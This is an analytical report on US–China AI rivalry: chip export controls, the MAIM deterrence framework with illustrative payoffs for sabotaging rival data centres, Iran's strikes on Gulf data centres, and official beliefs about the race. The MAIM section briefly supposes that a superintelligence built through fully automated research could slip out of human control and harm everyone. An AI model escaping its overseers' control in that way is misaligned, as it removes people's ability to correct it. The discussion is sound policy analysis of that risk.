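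Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a post in his technology newsletter, observes that Washington and the American laboratories moved that month to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once. If Chinese models had stayed close because of these three, the gap should soon widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports a possible lag of up to nine months. That would be substantially longer than 93 days, but still in the lower half of the range in the table.

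### What the controls have achieved so far

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, could run Huawei chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They used satellite images to estimate how much heat the cooling equipment could remove, worked out from this how much power the computers could use, and then estimated how many chips that power would run.

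Their 90 per cent confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000. If their figure for Colossus 2 is right, the Chinese site has between 3 and 12 per cent of its capacity. They know of only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity, so power is not the constraint.

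Production is even more unequal. Somala and Bye, who like Cottier work with Epoch AI, expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Huawei's main chip for the year has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so Nvidia's expected output is roughly 25 times Huawei's in total computing power. Most estimates put the gap between the United States and China lower, at seven to nine times, probably because Chinese companies also use American chips and chips from other Chinese makers.

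It is harder to establish how much of this the controls caused. Chinese chipmakers would presumably be behind TSMC anyway, much as Soviet computer makers would have lagged without CoCom. But withholding lithography machines seems to have had a clear effect, because SMIC is weakest on density and Chinese versions of the machines will probably not be ready until after 2030. Without controls, Chinese companies could also have bought as many Nvidia chips as they could afford.

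The effect on models is less certain. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses rented Nvidia chips entirely. If it released a model every twelve months instead of every six, its newest model would be three months older on average. But Moonshot's forecast concerns a rule that had barely taken effect, and the company had released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, only weeks before.

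DeepSeek has had some success with Chinese chips. It said that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026). Running a finished model is easier than training a new one, so this does not show that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for training. But serving customers on Huawei chips helps with training indirectly, because it frees Nvidia chips for research.

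### Substitutes and lost sales

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, has long argued that controls push China to build its own chip industry, while sales would keep it dependent on American technology. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, helps test this argument by estimating the ratio of American compute to the compute available to Chinese firms under two policies. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, the ratio falls to 5 by 2030, or to 3 if China succeeds in expanding its own production. Under strict controls, the ratio doubles from 6 to 12 in 2027, then rises to 17 in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly or falls to 5 if it grows fast.

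If strict controls caused the fast growth in Chinese production, the gap in 2030 would be about five to one under either policy, and the United States would have gained nothing by then from giving up the sales. A supporter of controls can reply that Beijing was already pursuing self-reliance and would continue whatever Washington sold it. *Made in China 2025*, a 2015 industrial plan, set targets for domestic chips years before the controls. The controls could still have sped up Chinese production, because they gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have preferred Nvidia. Huawei now has more customers than it can supply. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that the company has postponed selling its AI chips abroad.

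China is also working on its own lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that scientists in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generates extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet produced a working chip. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030 in both performance and output.

The effect of chip controls depends heavily on when AGI arrives. If it comes in 2027 or 2028, as the AI Futures Project thinks likely, Chinese substitutes will probably be too late to matter. If it takes until the late 2030s, the controls may have led China to build a complete chip industry of its own, leaving it no reason to fear an embargo.

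Blocking chip sales loses the seller less revenue than it first appears. When Washington blocked the H20 in 2025, Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could not use. But a company that cannot make enough chips for all its customers can sell many of those meant for China elsewhere. The larger loss would come later, if supply caught up with demand after Chinese developers had written their software for Huawei's chips.

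### Retaliation and China's own controls

Controls may also convince Chinese leaders that the United States means to keep their country weak, and Sullivan's aim gives them some grounds for thinking so. When Congress moved to add the three chip measures to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China can also retaliate. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which are essential for many motors and weapons, and it used restrictions on them to gain concessions in the 2025 trade dispute.

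An embargo can bring a war closer, though American policymakers sometimes defend chip controls as a mild alternative to force. In the summer of 1941, the United States cut off oil to Japan, which got most of its supply from America, in response to Japanese expansion in Indochina. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, before its reserves ran down. China's position is less desperate because its stock of AI chips is still growing, though more slowly than America's. Its position would look more like Japan's if Chinese leaders came to believe that AGI was close and that their chips would not be enough.

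China has begun to withhold AI technology too. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would cover companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not foreigners who use them through a website or an app. It would exempt technology already public and make licences easier to get for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

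The American rules deny China chips it needs, while these draft rules mostly protect what Chinese companies know. If China applied them strictly, American laboratories would learn less from Chinese research, but they depend on it far less than Chinese laboratories depend on American chips. The draft rules might have more effect on Chinese AI companies, by deterring them from moving their work abroad.

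### The stakes over Taiwan

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. When Chinese companies could order their best chips there, a war that wrecked the factories would have hurt both sides. Chinese companies still buy many less advanced chips from Taiwan, but export controls have reduced what China's AI industry would lose in such a war.

If a blockade or attack stopped Taiwan's chip exports, the United States would lose its main source of new compute. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If American capacity stopped growing and China's total capacity grew at that rate, China would close a ninefold gap in about 2.4 years. A Chinese government that expected to lose the race to AGI might see this as a reason to blockade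 or attack Taiwan, even if it could not capture any working factories.

That calculation overstates China's prospects. Its own chip factories rely on imported machines, parts and chemicals, and a war would interrupt those supplies. American companies would also keep the chips they already had, which might be enough to reach superintelligence if they were within a year of it. Above all, a war over Taiwan could bring in the United States and become nuclear, which would harm China far more than a lag in AI. Chinese leaders have wanted Taiwan for reasons unrelated to chips, so the controls are more likely to influence when they act than whether they want to.

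Washington is trying to reduce its dependence on Taiwan by having TSMC build factories in Arizona, which began making wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2025. As that production grows, China would gain less from cutting off Taiwan's exports. But the United States would have less reason to defend the island, and if Beijing noticed that, a war could become more likely.

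## Stopping a rival by sabotage or attack

Export controls slow a rival down, but they do little about the chips it already has. A government that thought its rival was months away from superintelligence might consider wrecking the rival's AI projects instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers can already do this to each other, and that the threat of such attacks could deter them all from seeking dominance. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta.

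### How the threat is meant to work

A state's bid for superintelligence endangers other states because it may use the system to dominate them, or may lose control of the system, which could then harm everyone. Hendrycks and his co-authors think loss of control is highly likely if a developer hands AI research over entirely to AI and runs it at full speed, a process they call an "intelligence recursion". Promising to use the system peacefully does not remove this danger, so even an ally might want to stop a reckless project.

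The paper describes a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Espionage reveals what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage makes the rival's work slower or less successful, ideally without any sign of an attack.
3. Open cyberattacks disrupt data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks destroy data centres or power stations.
5. Wider hostilities threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

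"Superintelligence Strategy" says that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary and that it is not recommending attacks of any kind. The hope is that a state will not start a project it expects others to disable. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) threatens to make the project fail, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attacker afterwards.

For the threat to deter without causing a war, several conditions have to hold:

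- Each state knows what would provoke sabotage and what might follow, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.
- States can spy on or inspect each other's projects well enough to tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary AI service.
- Large data centres remain vulnerable. The model here is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences.
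- Data centres are far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- Terrorists and reckless governments, which threats might not deter, cannot get large numbers of AI chips.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope it will lead states to accept inspections, since rivals are less likely to sabotage a state that can prove its project is harmless.

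### When an attack pays

An attack is worthwhile only if:

pL > c + eW

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, and L is the loss the attacker would avoid by stopping the rival's superintelligence. On the other side, c is the direct cost, e is the chance of escalation, and W is the attacker's loss from escalation. In the following example, L is 100 and W is 500. All the numbers are illustrative.

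| Action | p | c | e | Expected cost | Benefit if the programme ends | Benefit if it is only delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 30% | 1 | 1% | 6 | 30 | 9 |
| Open cyberattack | 50% | 3 | 5% | 28 | 50 | 15 |
| Missile strike | 80% | 10 | 30% | 160 | 80 | 24 |

The last column assumes that a delay prevents 30 per cent of the loss. Covert sabotage is worthwhile whether it ends the programme or only delays it, while an open cyberattack is worthwhile only if it ends the programme. A missile strike is not worthwhile in either case. For it to be worthwhile, the chance of escalation would have to be below 14 per cent if the strike ended the programme, or below 2.8 per cent if it only caused a delay. Attacks on nuclear programmes have mostly delayed them, so the last column is probably the more realistic.

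The loss a delay prevents depends on what the attacker does with the time. If the rival's superintelligence arrives six months late but does just as much harm, and the attacker discounts future losses by 10 per cent a year, the delay reduces the discounted loss by only about 5 per cent. Covert sabotage would then be worth about 1.5, much less than its expected cost of 6.

A leader close to superintelligence could gain far more from delaying a rival than one further away, because even a short delay might keep the rival from reaching AGI before the leader reaches superintelligence. Such a delay might be worth nearly as much to the leader as ending the rival's programme.

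If a state trailing by three months sabotages the leader and sets it back by six, it gains a three-month lead, and the former leader then has the same reason to sabotage it. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest as a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. Adding decisive weapons or preemptive strikes makes the model less stable, while adding the accumulating risks of misuse and misaligned AI could make cooperation possible.

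An attacker that only delays its rival may also have to attack again. If each open cyberattack carried a 5 per cent risk of escalation, ten would carry about a 40 per cent risk of at least one escalation.

### Whether China would carry out the threat

Most writing on MAIM assumes that the United States is ahead and that China would do the sabotage. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is, given the ones before it:

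- China expects the United States to disempower it by developing superintelligence alone (70 per cent). This means that the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power.
- China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- The United States backs down because it does not want to risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as its proponents predict. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, offers the figures as personal judgements. They also imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. Some of those cases would not lead to war, because the United States might carry on in better-protected data centres, but 17 per cent is still alarming.

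The first claim depends partly on how fast AI improves. If superintelligence follows AGI within days, China may not notice in time. If it takes many years, China can probably keep up and has little to fear. Delaney thinks it is more likely to take months to years, which would give China time to respond. Security at American laboratories is so poor that Chinese spies could probably follow the technical work, but they would find it much harder to predict how the technology would change the balance of power. China might also trust its nuclear weapons to protect it, as Fearon would expect.

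Delaney and Peter Wildeford had earlier questioned whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two were probably only months apart. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that fully automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. If Beijing thought this unlikely, and the chance that China expected to be disempowered were only 30 per cent, Delaney's overall estimate would fall to 11 per cent. The argument for MAIM is therefore weakest when China is close behind, as it seems to be now.

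### The main objections

The most common objection to MAIM is that states cannot see each other's progress clearly enough. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats a criticism he first made with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They doubted that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other with growing paranoia.

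Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would spy on each other and fear the worst even without MAIM, which would at least give them a reason to accept inspections. This is a fair reply, but acting on suspicion makes false suspicions more harmful. If the attacker thinks there is only an even chance that its rival is making a bid for superintelligence, the benefits in the table halve and the costs stay the same. Covert sabotage that only causes a delay is then worth 4.5, less than its expected cost of 6. Uncertainty should therefore restrain a government that weighs the odds calmly, but it might not restrain a frightened one.

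David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also warns that an intelligence recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time needed at months to years, and that inspections would let states agree on an earlier limit if necessary. An earlier limit would leave more time to respond but would also prohibit more ordinary research, so states would be less willing to accept it.

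Critics also say that MAIM has no clear red lines, meaning thresholds that would trigger sabotage. Delaney points out that the leader could expand its computing capacity and training runs so gradually that its rival never saw an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. For example, American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

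But unlike a power cut, which everyone can see, the automation of research happens gradually. AI already speeds up Anthropic's research considerably, according to METR, and AI's share of the work could rise to 99 per cent without crossing a line drawn at full autonomy. A state could keep a few people in charge on paper and deny that it had started a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states clarify such cases through continuing talks and, if those fail, through limited sabotage. That could work if both sides were patient, but the first act of sabotage might take the target state completely by surprise.

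Another objection is that the target could disperse or copy its systems. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney adds that the leader might continue in underground data centres, or spread a training run over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the most advanced AI still depends on a few enormous data centres and on fragile chip supply chains. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that building data centres underground could take three to five times as long as usual, and that total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars.

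These arguments partly concern different targets. Interrupting one very large training run may require disabling only a few sites, while crippling a whole AI industry requires disabling hundreds. Once training is over, the owner can keep copies of the model elsewhere and needs only enough chips to run them. An attack is therefore most effective before training finishes, when the evidence of danger is also weakest.

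China probably has fewer of the largest data centres, so the United States would find it easier to slow China's training than China would to slow America's. The country with more compute is better able to carry out this kind of attack and to survive one.

Abecassis and the RAND critics also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. They argue that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to spend some of its research money on protection, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. A better answer is that their red line rules out only fully automated research. A state that gave that up would keep the rest of its AI industry, which sabotage might otherwise damage, so the threat is more likely to work if it demands less.

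The hardest objection to answer is that the victim may retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence because a state may not know who sabotaged its project and so may be unable to punish anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by stopping the project and needs no punishment. That answers the comparison, but a victim that did identify the attacker could still retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance is itself aggression, which makes sabotage proportionate self-defence, and that international norms will come to reflect this. The victim is unlikely to agree, especially if it believed it was protecting itself from the same rival.

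Their case is much stronger for limited sabotage, which leaves time to negotiate before anything worse happens, than for missile strikes. Mazarr observes that MAIM depends on each side being able to stop the other's AI by striking first, whereas peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to disarm the other that way.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

The war with Iran provided the first real evidence of what happens when a state attacks large commercial data centres. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking it, Iran launched swarms of drones at American data centres in the Gulf. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that Amazon's damaged sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in September. Amazon said it had been unable to restore its Bahrain facility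 and one of its data zones in the Emirates, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers permanently lost their data.

In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed a bigger success, saying they had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Their claim is less reliable than Amazon's statements about the damage.

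The drone attacks support Hendrycks and Khoja's view that data centres are vulnerable, since a country far weaker than the United States disabled large sites for more than six months. But Amazon told its customers to move their work to other regions, and American companies kept releasing stronger models while the sites were offline. This supports Mazarr's view that a large AI industry can survive the loss of a few buildings.

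The attacks are much weaker evidence about escalation, because the war had already begun. Iran was retaliating for the bombing, not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. It also hit buildings in the Gulf, where the United States had less at stake than it would have in Virginia or Tennessee.

The strikes may have done more damage to future investment than to existing AI. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a huge data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi, but had not signed a lease by September. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the Emirates were considering underground data centres. Under MAIM, states are supposed to avoid burying data centres, but a country within range of Iranian drones has a good reason to do it. A rival that saw such construction elsewhere could not easily tell whether it was a precaution or preparation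 for a bid for dominance.

### Making an attack unattractive

A leader that wants to avoid becoming a target can try to change its rival's calculation. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller groups the possible measures into three approaches, each affecting a different part of the formula above.

"Protect and preempt" reduces p, the chance that an attack succeeds. A state can hide, disperse or defend its AI facilities, and keep spare capacity to recover quickly. It might also destroy the rival's means of attack first, which could start the war it was trying to prevent. Protection costs money in advance and may slow AI development, and the attacker can look for whatever the defender has left exposed. Mueller notes that protection deters little if the attacker has little to lose by attacking. In the example, covert sabotage that could end the programme would be worthwhile at any chance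 of success above 6 per cent.

"Threaten and respond" makes a state expect to lose more if it attacks. American and Chinese nuclear weapons probably already deter large missile strikes, but a threat to use them in response to minor sabotage would not be believable. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not be enough either, because a state that is losing the race might sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy better ones. The threat is also weak if the attacker expects to remain anonymous, so Mueller recommends getting better at tracing attacks, which would not threaten anybody.

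"Reassure and reward" reduces L, the loss the rival expects if it does nothing. The leader could share some benefits of AI or be more open about its plans. Mueller also advises the leader not to exaggerate the military power AGI would bring. Governments have limited influence over such claims, because AI companies attract investment by promising that their technology will transform everything.

Some of these measures conflict. A state can't fully protect its data centres and also leave them vulnerable to reassure its rival. Openness may reduce suspicion, but it also helps the rival choose targets.

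*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops the protective approach into a plan for the United States. It proposes making the country's AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against new weapons that rivals might develop with AI. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and leave the government with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

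According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), a critical review posted on a blog, Rideout rejects sprinting to AGI because it relies on too many assumptions. The United States would have to reach AGI first, benefit quickly, keep its advantage, avoid an attack on the way and manage the disruption at home. If each of these had an independent 80 per cent chance, the chance of all five happening would be only 33 per cent.

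The review's main criticism is that resilience may not help if AGI improves itself so quickly that the other side can never catch up, even with every data centre protected. This is a serious weakness if an intelligence explosion is likely, but much less so if Fearon is right that a nuclear-armed state could still defend itself. Another criticism is that Rideout would probably not be cheap, since spare capacity and protected sites take money that could go into research.

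Mazarr proposes a similar policy, Resilient Equilibrium, which puts more emphasis than MAIM on mutual restraint and on keeping up with the rival's AI. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small, uneven steps, so neither side will face a single moment when it must attack or submit. His policy therefore suits a slow transition better than the sudden one that MAIM's proponents fear.

### How protection can encourage a bid for dominance

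Protecting AI projects makes attacking them less tempting, but it also makes a bid for dominance safer for the protected state. For example, if a successful bid is worth 100 to the leader and a sabotaged one −50, a 70 per cent chance of sabotage gives the bid an expected value of −5, so the leader does better not to try. If protection reduces that chance to 30 per cent, the expected value rises to 55.

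The rival can foresee this, so it may want to attack before the protection is ready. An underground data centre that takes years to build gives the rival plenty of time to do so. This is a smaller version of the commitment problem behind preventive war, because the leader cannot easily make a credible promise never to use a protected site to seek dominance.

Partial protection could also push the rival towards more violent methods. In the earlier example, better computer security might cut the chance that covert sabotage succeeds from 30 to 5 per cent, so sabotage would no longer be worthwhile. A missile strike would not be worthwhile either if the rival stood to lose 100. But if the rival thought its survival was at stake and put the loss at 300, a strike that ended the programme would be worth 240, against an expected cost of 160. For this reason, Delaney suggests that people who favour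 MAIM should not want the highest level of computer security at AI companies.

Weak security is risky for the leader because a rival that can sabotage a model can probably steal it too. Terrorists might also benefit, and Hendrycks and colleagues want strong security against them. A company would probably struggle to keep out criminals and terrorists while staying vulnerable to Chinese intelligence, although a large state can get past defences that would stop most other attackers.

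For a leader that does not seek dominance, the best compromise is probably to prioritise recovering from an attack over fortifying against one. Spare capacity spread across many ordinary data centres would keep hospitals, banks and armed forces running after an attack, but would do less to protect a single enormous training run. A buried supercomputer would protect the training run better but do less to keep those institutions running, and it would alarm the rival more. This distinction will become less useful if developers learn to train their best models across many distant sites, because the spare capacity could then also support a bid for superintelligence.

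## What Washington and Beijing believe about the race

A government deciding whether to hinder a rival has to act on its beliefs about AGI, which may be wrong. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that these beliefs matter more for deterrence than how fast AGI is actually approaching or what it will do. In the earlier example of a large shift in power and a war with small losses, the leader attacks if it thinks its rival has more than a 59 per cent chance of a breakthrough. A government that put the chance at 70 per cent would therefore attack even if the true chance was 10 per cent.

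Nobody can directly observe what Washington and Beijing believe about the race. Politicians talk about AI to win votes and budgets, and executives talk about it to attract investors. What a government spends or gives up is better evidence than such talk, because faking a belief that way would require real sacrifices.

### What American officials say

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). The commission used the term for systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence. It offered little evidence that China had such a programme, though one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. By February 2026 Helberg was an Under Secretary of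 State.

The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, the plan treats winning as essential to national security and the economy. Trump wrote in the plan that breakthroughs in technologies such as AI could "reshape the global balance of power".

It is less clear what the administration thinks winning would mean. Its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, states that America is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win. But the site explains that whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and security rewards. This describes a contest for market share, in which a country that falls behind can still recover by winning customers. American officials made a similar case at a summit in India in February,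 where they offered American technology to allies and rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

The name "Super Intelligence" also makes the American position look more extreme than it is. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", but Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out that the order gives it the existing legal definition of AI. Officially, then, a race for Super Intelligence is a race for any kind of AI, including ordinary software. A Chinese analyst who didn't know this might read the website as an open bid for superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage.

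On the same day, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with technology companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Under the Accord, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). These commitments are evidence of some concern about safety, but they are not much evidence of what the government believes a Chinese lead would mean.

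Trump has talked about winning at AI but has also called for some caution. Rendall and colleagues quote his September 2026 declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In December he explained why he preferred "super" to "artificial", and added that AI might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

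Other American politicians talk more about China than about the technology. *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead. Two days later Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the superhero of the contest and China the supervillain. At the same event, which was about export controls, Senator Jim Banks called it a moral race as well as an economic one. Mast had sponsored a bill to tighten those controls, so he had reason to make the danger sound urgent. Politicians can also say such things without believing in an intelligence explosion. American politicians have expressed similar fears about Chinese shipbuilding and mobile networks.

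### What the United States does

Trump has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, with conditions. A government that thought its rival's AGI would threaten its survival would presumably not let that rival buy the chips to build it. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. They also see much less secrecy than there was in the nuclear arms race.

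Nvidia's chip sales to China make more sense if winning means market share. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI in 2025, argued that the United States would win if most of the world used American chips and models. On that view, when a Chinese company buys from Nvidia, Huawei loses a customer. The same sale looks reckless to anyone who expects superintelligence within two years, because the chips would arrive in time to help China build it.

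The closest existing program to the commission's Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 with an order comparing it to the original Manhattan Project. It brings 15 federal agencies together with companies, universities and national laboratories to apply AI to scientific problems. But its purpose is to speed up science, and the leading models still belong to private companies that sell access to them abroad.

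Some of Washington's actions are consistent with a race. The Commerce Department has restricted renting chips to Chinese companies, and Congress is moving to ban sales of newer chips. Different parts of the government seem to hold different beliefs, and the president has changed his policy more than once. Chinese leaders therefore can't safely infer from today's sales that they will be able to buy chips when AGI seems close.

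### What China plans and buys

China's State Council published a plan in 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, told officials to pay attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators use either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI" for this phrase, so it could refer to human-level machines or to systems like ChatGPT.

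Later Chinese policy has concentrated on using AI. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi Jinping acknowledged that China had gaps to close and called for self-reliance and practical applications. That August, the State Council's "AI Plus" plan set targets for the adoption of AI devices and agents of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A government that expected an intelligence explosion in 2028 would have little reason to set adoption targets for 2030.

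China's treatment of Nvidia also suggests that Beijing is not in a desperate hurry. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the chips that Washington still allowed, partly because they suspected the chips could be secretly tracked or disabled and partly to help domestic suppliers. If Beijing were desperate, it would probably have let companies buy the chips and dealt with the security problem afterwards.

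Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as his company's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and only a starting point, and set out stages by which AI would reach superintelligence and improve itself. Alibaba had already promised to invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in AI and cloud computing over three years. Amazon invested more than twice that amount in 2025 alone, though not all of it in AI.

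*America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026), an opinion column, compares the United States to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner. Rapley thinks Beijing takes many dangers of AI more seriously than Washington does, including job losses, cyberattacks and threats to political stability. But AI that improves itself without human direction does not seem imminent in China. Chinese officials therefore feel that Americans are welcome to slow down if they fear what their own laboratories might create, but that China has no need to.

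This resembles the "fast follower" strategy Mueller describes, in which China lets the Americans reach AGI first and then puts it to better use. A fast follower would see little point in attacking the leader, since that would interrupt the research it hoped to copy.

Chinese conduct fits this description, but Beijing would act in much the same way if it wanted to race and lacked the chips. Beijing has discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips, which is some evidence that it is choosing to follow. The evidence would be stronger if China had as much compute as the United States and still put adoption first.

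Following quickly is also safe only if China can safely come second, which depends on how long the Americans take to get from AGI to superintelligence. Suppose China is six months behind when they reach AGI. If they then need two years to reach superintelligence, China will have had its own AGI for 18 months by that point, but if they need only three months, China will face a superintelligence before it has AGI. If the Chinese government came to expect the shorter interval and believed that superintelligence would be decisive, it would have to stop following and try to speed up its own work, bargain with the United States or sabotage American projects. Its present calm therefore depends on a belief that could change quickly if American laboratories started to advance much faster.

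The table compares what both countries are doing with what one might expect from a state that believed AGI was only a few years away and would be decisive.

| Expected conduct | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Run a crash programme under state control | Private companies lead | No public sign of one |
| Keep the best models secret | Companies sell access to most of them | Companies publish many of theirs |
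| Obtain every advanced chip it can | Companies buy as many as they can | Regulators have discouraged some purchases |
| Deny chips to the rival | Partly | Has few to deny |

Neither country acts as though its government firmly believes this. The United States comes closer, but mainly because its companies are investing so much, and they may be doing it for profit.

### Whether the race is an American story

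Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, goes further in a 2026 book chapter, "The most dangerous fiction". In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They think some Americans sincerely believe the story while others may be inflating the threat, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. In August 2026, for example, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for actions to speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals, which would also help Meta. Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

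The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a well-known case. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds that could reach America. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful. The United States still deployed more than a thousand of its own, and the Soviet Union then built a force to match. Rendall and colleagues fear something similar in AI, because China may feel compelled to race if people come to believe that it is already racing.

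But the industry's interests conflict. Companies that train models gain from a story that justifies subsidies and keeps Chinese competitors short of chips. Nvidia loses sales because of the same story and has lobbied against export controls. A purely commercial explanation would have to show why the companies that train models have been more persuasive than Nvidia, and the permission to sell H200s suggests that they haven't always been.

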